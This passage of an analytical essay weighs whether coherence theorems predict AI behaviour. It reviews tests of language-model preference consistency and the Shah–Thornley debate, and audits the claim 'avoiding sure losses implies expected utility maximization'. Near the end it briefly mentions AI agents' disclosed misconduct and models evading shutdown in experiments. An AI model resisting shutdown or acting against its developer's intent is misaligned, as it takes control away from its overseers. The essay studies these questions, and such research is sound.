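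### Small improvements and hidden cycles

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied outcomes in small steps. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, used an AI model to write three worse and three better versions of each, and checked the results. They then compared all seven versions, the original and its six variants, with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should choose a version at least as often as the next worse one. Their main score is the share of these seven-version sequences in which the rate at which the model chooses a version never falls as the versions improve.

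| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the medium one, both with and without reasoning. Letting a model reason first helped every GPT-5.4 model but hurt GLM-4.5. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so they didn't fail because they misunderstood which version was better.

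The score is strict, because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail. Seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts, so even 25% shows a good deal of order. But a model that ignored the improvements would score 100%, and Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, changed its choices very little from the worst version to the best.

These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Three outcomes picked at random usually differ so much in value that a little inconsistency rarely produces a cycle. Inconsistency is easier to detect among neighbouring versions of one outcome because their values are close.

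Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that such inconsistency is not random noise around a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and the victims in self-driving car dilemmas. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, a single ranking with equal noise on every item implies that it will choose A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models fell short of this standard by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

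The condition about equal noise matters because Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary from outcome to outcome. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, their formula predicts that A beats B 84% of the time but beats C only 75% of the time, even though the averages give a single ranking. An outright cycle is harder to explain, because under their formula the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. The model GPT-OSS 20B produced such a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

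Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next, like the company board whose directors' votes form a cycle. They estimated that Gemma 4 31B used one ranking for the car dilemmas and about three for jokes. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. They also estimated almost five rankings for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, where there is only one correct order, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from patchy knowledge rather than conflicting values. Their method was also less reliable on artificial data with five rankings than with four or fewer.

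Whether a model counts as transitive depends partly on how consistent researchers require it to be. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests rankings of seven moral principles against two standards. Under the weaker standard, the model must judge a violation of the higher-ranked principle to be worse at least half the time, and under the stricter one, at least 90% of the time. A model that did so 60% of the time for every pair would meet only the weaker standard.

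### Checking axioms without an answer key

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes a more systematic way to test models, using theorems that state exactly when a finite set of answers fits some probabilities or some utility function. Savage's theorem, by contrast, requires preferences over every conceivable act, which nobody can collect. No finite number of questions can test continuity, since an agent that has refused every gamble on its life so far might still accept one with a smaller risk. Andrews's tests need only the model's answers and no record of which are correct.

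The first theorem, by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, concerns beliefs. A set of stated probabilities fits the laws of probability if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees the model a loss. Yudkowsky's coin, with a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, fails this test. Andrews also measures how badly a model fails, using the largest guaranteed loss when the possible payouts add up to £1. For the coin this loss is 15p, because a ticket paying 50p on heads and another paying 50p on tails would together cost 65p and return 50p.

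The second theorem, by the economist Sydney Afriat, concerns purchases. The tester gives the model a budget and a list of prices, lets it choose what to buy, and repeats this with different prices. For example:

| | Apples cost | Oranges cost | The model buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges (£10) | £8 |
| Second trip | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges (£10) | £8 |

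On each trip the model could have bought the other basket and had £2 left over. It therefore seems to prefer the basket with more oranges on the first trip and the one with more apples on the second. No utility function that values having more fruit fits both choices. Afriat proved that some utility function fits a set of purchases if they contain no such contradiction, either directly or through a longer chain of choices. His efficiency index measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, and a fully consistent shopper scores 1.

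A model might pass both tests and still fail to combine its beliefs with its preferences when it makes decisions. Andrews therefore adds a third test, based on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. This test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can together account for a model's investments.

These tests avoid Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes something, for much the same reason as Wentworth's use of resources did. The tester decides in advance what the goods are and what they cost, so inconsistent choices can't be explained away as a preference for one particular sequence of purchases. If the model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that it is irrational by the test's standard, though its answers to new questions might.

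Passing the tests is little evidence of which goods a model prefers, since a model that spends every budget on medicine and one that spends every budget on cigarettes are both consistent. Andrews stresses this point and offers the tests as a supplement to other ways of evaluating and training models. Passing doesn't establish that a model's preferences are complete either, because an agent with preferential gaps could pick one of the utility functions its preferences allow and consistently make purchases that maximize it.

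The results Andrews reviews depend heavily on the test. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average on Afriat's index, higher than people in similar experiments. But the test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to choose inconsistently. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and fewer when models reasoned for longer. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that such inconsistencies leave language models open to money pumps and to bets they are certain to lose.

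### From questionnaires to conduct

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions, and a model's answers may not predict what it does over a long task. Andrews reports that even within questionnaires, Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities models stated did not fully explain their decisions. The axioms are also harder to test on long tasks. Checking transitivity requires repeated choices among the same options, but an agent repairing software changes its situation with every step. The software runs in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which could last up to 250 messages, show that an agent's results vary more when it takes more actions, but they don't measure what the agent prefers.

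An agent can satisfy every axiom without pursuing anything, as Shah's twitching robot does, so some researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness instead. An early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), estimates how many times more likely an agent's policy is to come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. If a classifier starts from even odds and gives an 80% chance that the policy came from optimization, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In toy environments with ten states, the best clue was whether the policy stayed put, which optimized policies did less often.

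Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell whether a version of the language model LLaMA-2-7B had learned from feedback on a few words of each text or on all of them. The classifier still worked on versions trained on a second set of mathematics problems. Its success gives some information about how a model was trained, but is far from showing that the model has a goal.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases of misconduct by its own agents. The cases show that an agent can act in ways its developer did not intend, but they don't show whether the agents' preferences are transitive or complete, as the axioms require, because each case records one course of action rather than a set of choices among the same options. A lasting goal, a misread instruction or a one-off lapse could each produce the same record. Running the same task many times would help separate a steady tendency from a lapse, and varying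 what the agent stood to gain or lose would begin to show which trade-offs it would make.

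## How to apply a theorem to a real AI system

Anyone who uses a theorem to predict an AI system's behaviour has to decide which of its conditions to check and which to mention. Rohin Shah and Elliott Thornley argued about which to mention in February 2023, in the comments on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley had written that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Shah thought this was unfair to the writers Thornley had quoted. He argued that turning mathematics into English always loses something, because many of a theorem's conditions are part of its definitions and don't appear in any list of axioms.

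Shah gave a small theorem of his own as an example. An agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another. If nobody can profit by taking it through a series of moves that ends where it started, its preferences are not circular. If such an agent would pay £2 to move from a village to a town, and £3 to move from the town to a city, it must demand at least £5 to move from the city back to the village. Shah pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness without mentioning it, because the agent has a price for every possible move. The theorem also assumes that these prices stay the same over time.

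Shah's rule was that a summary should give the conclusion and any conditions that readers may not accept or that limit where the theorem applies. Under this rule, one can fairly complain that a writer failed to highlight an important condition, but not merely that the summary leaves a condition out. Thornley agreed that summaries lose information but didn't think this excused the writers he had quoted, since a true version takes only a few more words. Both men accepted one such version, that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, it must act as if it maximizes expected utility. They also agreed that these theorems can't support an argument for AI risk without a separate reason to expect that an AI will have goals. Shah thought it was more important for writers to mention that assumption than to mention completeness.

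By Shah's own rule, though, the summary should include the completeness condition. Aumann doubted it in 1962, and Thornley's design for agents that accept shutdown depends on dropping it, so a reader who has never heard of the condition can't consider that design.

Another commenter objected that by Thornley's reasoning one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting. Arrow's theorem, the best known of these, shows that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Those conditions don't always hold either, but nobody denies that the theorem exists. The reply was that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable instead of ranking them. Someone who knows only the summary "every voting system is flawed" might never look for such a method, so the comparison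 gives Thornley some support.

### When a false assumption is harmless

Every model of an agent leaves something out, so a false condition counts against applying a theorem only to the extent that the conclusion depends on it. For example, if we ignore friction, a block slides down a 30-degree slope with an acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.01, the figure is 4.8, so ignoring friction makes little difference. But if we ignore friction when predicting whether a block will stay where someone puts it on a 5-degree slope, we will always conclude that it slides. With a coefficient of 0.3 it would stay put, so that conclusion comes entirely from the false assumption.

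In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin described "Galilean idealization", in which scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable and then gradually put the complications back. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, illustrate this with one of his examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr ignored relativistic effects on the electron, although it moves fast enough for them to matter slightly. Arnold Sommerfeld later added them. His version predicted finer details of hydrogen's spectrum and reproduced Bohr's results for slow electrons, which showed that those results had not depended on leaving relativity out. In the philosopher John Earman's version of this test, an effect that disappears when the idealization is removed was never real. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a similar standard, by which an idealization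 is harmless if correcting it would barely change the model's predictions.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished Galilean idealization from two other practices. In one, minimalist idealization, scientists keep only the few factors that matter most for what they want to explain. In the other, they use several models of the same thing, each wrong in a different way. Weisberg took the ultimate goal of Galilean idealization to be a complete description, which would make McMullin's test very hard to pass. Physicists in the 1920s didn't know what was inside a proton, and nobody today has a complete description of how a large neural network makes its choices. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan added that scientists seldom start from a full description and simplify it, so they usually have no full description to return to.

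Luo and Chua propose a weaker test, which is to compare the idealized model with a somewhat more realistic one and find out where the two agree. Some AI researchers have already done this. "The Off-Switch Game" allows the human to make mistakes and finds that the robot still has a reason to wait for the human's decision if the human is reliable enough. By contrast, when Tětek and colleagues allowed a self-modifying agent any planning error at all, the guarantee about its distant future no longer held.

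### Axioms as norms and as predictions

An axiom can be a norm about how an agent ought to choose or a prediction about how it will choose. Most people break the independence axiom in Allais's experiment. This refutes independence as a prediction about most people, but not as a norm, since most people might be choosing badly.

The difference between what is rational and what an AI will do affects the argument for completeness. Gustafsson's principle that only the options still open matter is a norm, and an AI that remembers what it has turned down can break it even if doing so is irrational. Bales concedes that it is "a little fast" to apply results about rationality to predictions about AI. He still suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

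A philosopher can defend a norm by argument alone, but a prediction needs evidence about how developers train the system or about the rivals who would exploit its weaknesses. Hibbard uses the axioms as a specification, which requires testing whether the finished system meets it.

### Six checks

These distinctions suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to apply a theorem to a particular system.

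1. **List every condition,** including those in the definitions, such as a price for every possible move. Cohen's list of six assumptions behind his argument about reward tampering is a good model.
2. **Give a reason to expect the system to meet each one.** "It would be irrational not to" is not enough.
3. **Relax each condition a little.** If the system nearly meets it, is the conclusion nearly true?
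4. **Redescribe the options.** Split one outcome into several, or merge several into one, and see whether the result survives. Thorstad did this to the power-seeking theorems when he replaced a single shutdown state with Dreamland.
5. **Name some behaviour that the conclusion rules out.** If there is none, the theorem predicts nothing.
6. **Take the theorem away** and see how much of the argument is left.

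The order of the checks matters little, but the fifth is often the quickest. It would have exposed the problem with the twitching robot immediately, because any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function over whole histories.

### An audit of one sentence

The coherence argument is often shortened to "an agent that avoids sure losses must maximize expected utility". To audit this claim, we can apply it to an imaginary AI agent that buys supplies for a company. Its developers trained it with a numerical score for each completed order. It has a budget, remembers past deals and has strict instructions never to risk leaking the company's bank details.

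| Condition | Does avoiding sure losses guarantee it? | Is there another reason to expect it here? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No, if the agent plans ahead and remembers what it has turned down | Some: training scored every order on one scale, but only for the kinds of order it included |
| Transitivity | Only in part | Yes: circular trades waste money, so training discourages common ones |
| Independence | No, if the agent can make a plan and stick to it | Little |
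| Continuity | No | No: its instructions forbid one risk at any price |
| Stable preferences | No | Little: the developers update the model, and the company changes its instructions |
| A fixed list of options with known odds | No | No: sellers change their offers, and the agent can search for more |
| Free computation | No | No: comparing every possible order takes too long |

Avoiding sure losses rules out circular preferences, but the transitivity axiom requires more than the absence of cycles. Gustafsson's money pump argument for transitivity assumes that preferences are complete, so any doubt about completeness extends to transitivity.

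Someone who violates independence but sticks to their original plan in Yudkowsky's version of Allais's experiment pays only the first penny and gets the gamble they wanted in return.

The result of the third check depends on the condition. Narrowly failing continuity is usually harmless. An agent that treats a leak as a loss of £1 million will pay a penny to remove any risk above one in 100 million, just as the purchasing agent would, so an analyst can treat the two alike for nearly every order. The exception is an agent that can always find another tiny risk to remove, like the robot that puts obeying shutdown above its task.

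Completeness is more troublesome, because getting closer to it can take an agent further from the conclusion that all four axioms support together. One commenter below Thornley's post remarked that an agent might have to think 100 times as long to fill all the gaps in its preferences properly, and that if it filled them arbitrarily, its preferences could become intransitive. In Thornley's example of the egg and the album, suppose the agent tosses a coin to settle whether it prefers the album to the egg, tosses again for the album and the egg minus a dollar, and keeps the results. A quarter of the time, it will end up preferring the album to the egg and the egg minus a dollar to the album. Since it also prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, its preferences are then circular, and a trader can exploit it at every step even though its preferences are complete.

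The fourth check is to decide what counts as an outcome. Suppose the purchasing agent buys a phone for £300, returns it for £290 and buys the same model again for £300. If the outcome is "the company has a phone", the agent has wasted £10, but if it is "the company has a phone with a full month left to return it", the agent may have paid £10 for a new return period. The analyst has to choose one description before looking at the agent's behaviour, and defend the choice. Here the company could decide, since it knows whether it cares about the return period.

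If the outcome is defined as supplies and money at the end of the month, the conclusion implies that an agent that knew the prices will not end the month with both fewer supplies and less money than another plan would have given it. An expected utility maximizer could still overpay a favourite supplier, buy itself computing power or let people switch it off, depending on its utility function. The conclusion alone doesn't imply any of the predictions that make the coherence argument alarming.

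The last check is what we can predict without the theorem. The informal argument is that training tends to remove habits that often cost the agent money, which is already a reason to expect less waste. The theorem would add precision. If the agent met all four axioms, a few measured choices would determine its preferences among many gambles it had never faced, as the 70% break-even point did for the bicycle and the holiday. This would help an analyst who can measure the agent's preferences.

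The version that Shah and Thornley both accepted also needs a correction. An agent that refuses to risk a leak at any odds can have complete and transitive preferences and avoid every dominated strategy, but no single utility function fits its choices. (Wald's theorem avoids this problem by taking numerical losses as given.) A sentence that survives the audit is longer:

*If an agent's preferences are complete and continuous, and any breach of transitivity or independence would lead it into a sure loss, then by avoiding sure losses it acts as if it maximizes expected utility for some utility function.*

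The theorem is true, but it doesn't predict anything about the purchasing agent until somebody shows that the agent meets its conditions. The company can more usefully predict that the agent will make fairly consistent trade-offs between price and quality on the kinds of order it saw often in training. The company can test this by giving the agent similar orders at different prices.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

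The audit leaves the agent's goals open, and several critics of the theorems have suggested how to specify them. Gallow concludes that nobody can predict troubling power-seeking without assuming more about what agents want, which leads Thorstad to ask which assumptions would be enough. He suggests looking at how developers build a system, how well it can learn and what they train it on. A machine with the hand-coded goal of curing cancer as fast as possible differs in all these respects from a language model that has learned from human writing about medicine and morality. An argument that specifies these things will cover fewer systems, but people can check it.

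Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a similar view from a wider critique of preferences as a basis for AI design. They consider expected utility theory only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave, and recommend mechanistic, economic or evolutionary analysis. For the purchasing agent, a mechanistic analysis might trace how the model represents prices, an economic one might examine what its owner and suppliers reward, and an evolutionary one might look at which versions its developers keep. They also argue that developers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't fit a single utility function overall. If so, completeness is partly a design decision, and a prediction about future AI has to account for what developers will choose.

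Wentworth, who had defended the coherence theorems, proposed in 2021 that researchers look for "selection theorems". Such a theorem would start from a process that keeps some agents and discards others, such as evolution, a market or a training run, and show what the survivors must be like. Financial markets illustrate the idea. If a contract that pays $1 when a share ends the month above $100 costs 40 cents, and one that pays $1 when it ends above $110 costs 15 cents, the 25-cent difference suggests that investors put the chance of a price between the two at 25%, ignoring interest and attitudes to risk. The prices are informative because traders who repeatedly misprice such contracts lose money and so have less to trade with. Wentworth wanted a similar theory to explain how a bacterium, unlike a rock, resembles an expected utility maximizer.

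Selection theorems would help with the second check, since they would connect an AI's preferences to the process that produced them. Another reader of Thornley's post similarly wanted results that start from evolutionary fitness and lead to instrumental convergence, and thought that several people in AI safety had treated theorems about rationality as if they implied such results. But a selection theorem would have its own conditions. It would have to specify which mistakes training penalizes and how often they occur, and it would support few conclusions about situations that training never covered. Wentworth considered the existing coherence theorems weak for this purpose, so he mainly offered a research programme.

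Bales thinks we shouldn't look for one correct model of advanced AI. He would use expected utility theory alongside informal ideas about goals and game theory for dealings between AI systems, people and institutions. He would also use predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science that says minds work by constantly predicting what they will sense next. He calls such models "small islands of evidence". This is good advice if the models make different mistakes. Agreement between a theorem and a study of how an AI system behaves during long tasks would count for more than agreement among theorems that share an assumption, because the theorem and the study are less likely to have the same flaw.

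Bales also considers whether we could drop the formal model once we know enough about an AI's goals. He thinks this idea is partly right but presents too stark a choice. A forecaster who knows that an agent wants to win chess games can predict a lot without a utility function, but may need one to predict how much risk the agent will take to win.

### The case for simple models

One objection to all this checking is that it requires details nobody will have until it is too late to use them. Bales himself gives a reason to think about advanced AI before we understand it well. The United States dropped the first nuclear bombs in 1945, but scientists took decades to understand nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. Meanwhile, the number of warheads rose to about 64,000 in 1986. A simple model that pointed to the danger in 1950 would have been valuable even if most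 of its numbers were wrong.

Simple models can also support modest conclusions without meeting every condition of a theorem. Grace argued that there is a pressure towards consistency, and her argument doesn't require any system to become fully consistent. A commenter replying to critics of the coherence argument said the standard prediction had always been that AI systems will be consistent enough in practice that people can't count on their inconsistencies to shut them down, not that they will be perfectly consistent. That prediction passes the fifth check, since it would be wrong if people could reliably stop advanced systems by exploiting contradictions in their preferences. It still needs evidence from real systems, and questionnaires in which a model chooses between A and B provide only a little.

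Learning that a theorem doesn't apply to an AI system is not evidence that the system is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI will resist being switched off, then raises the estimate to 40% after hearing of a theorem that seems to imply it will. When they learn that the theorem doesn't apply, they should return to about 10%, not drop to zero. Their estimate may stay higher if they have since seen models evade shutdown in experiments.

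Thorstad answers that governments and charities have begun to act on fears of existential risk from AI, and that such serious concern calls for an equally strong argument. He is right that a gap in an argument matters more when people use the argument to justify expensive measures. But a company that wants to give an AI agent control of something important also needs a strong argument that this is safe, and the failure of a power-seeking theorem doesn't provide one. The same reasoning applies when a reassuring theorem fails. If a developer was relying on the off-switch game's guarantee, Neth's objections mean the developer needs another safeguard, even though they don't show that robots will resist their owners.
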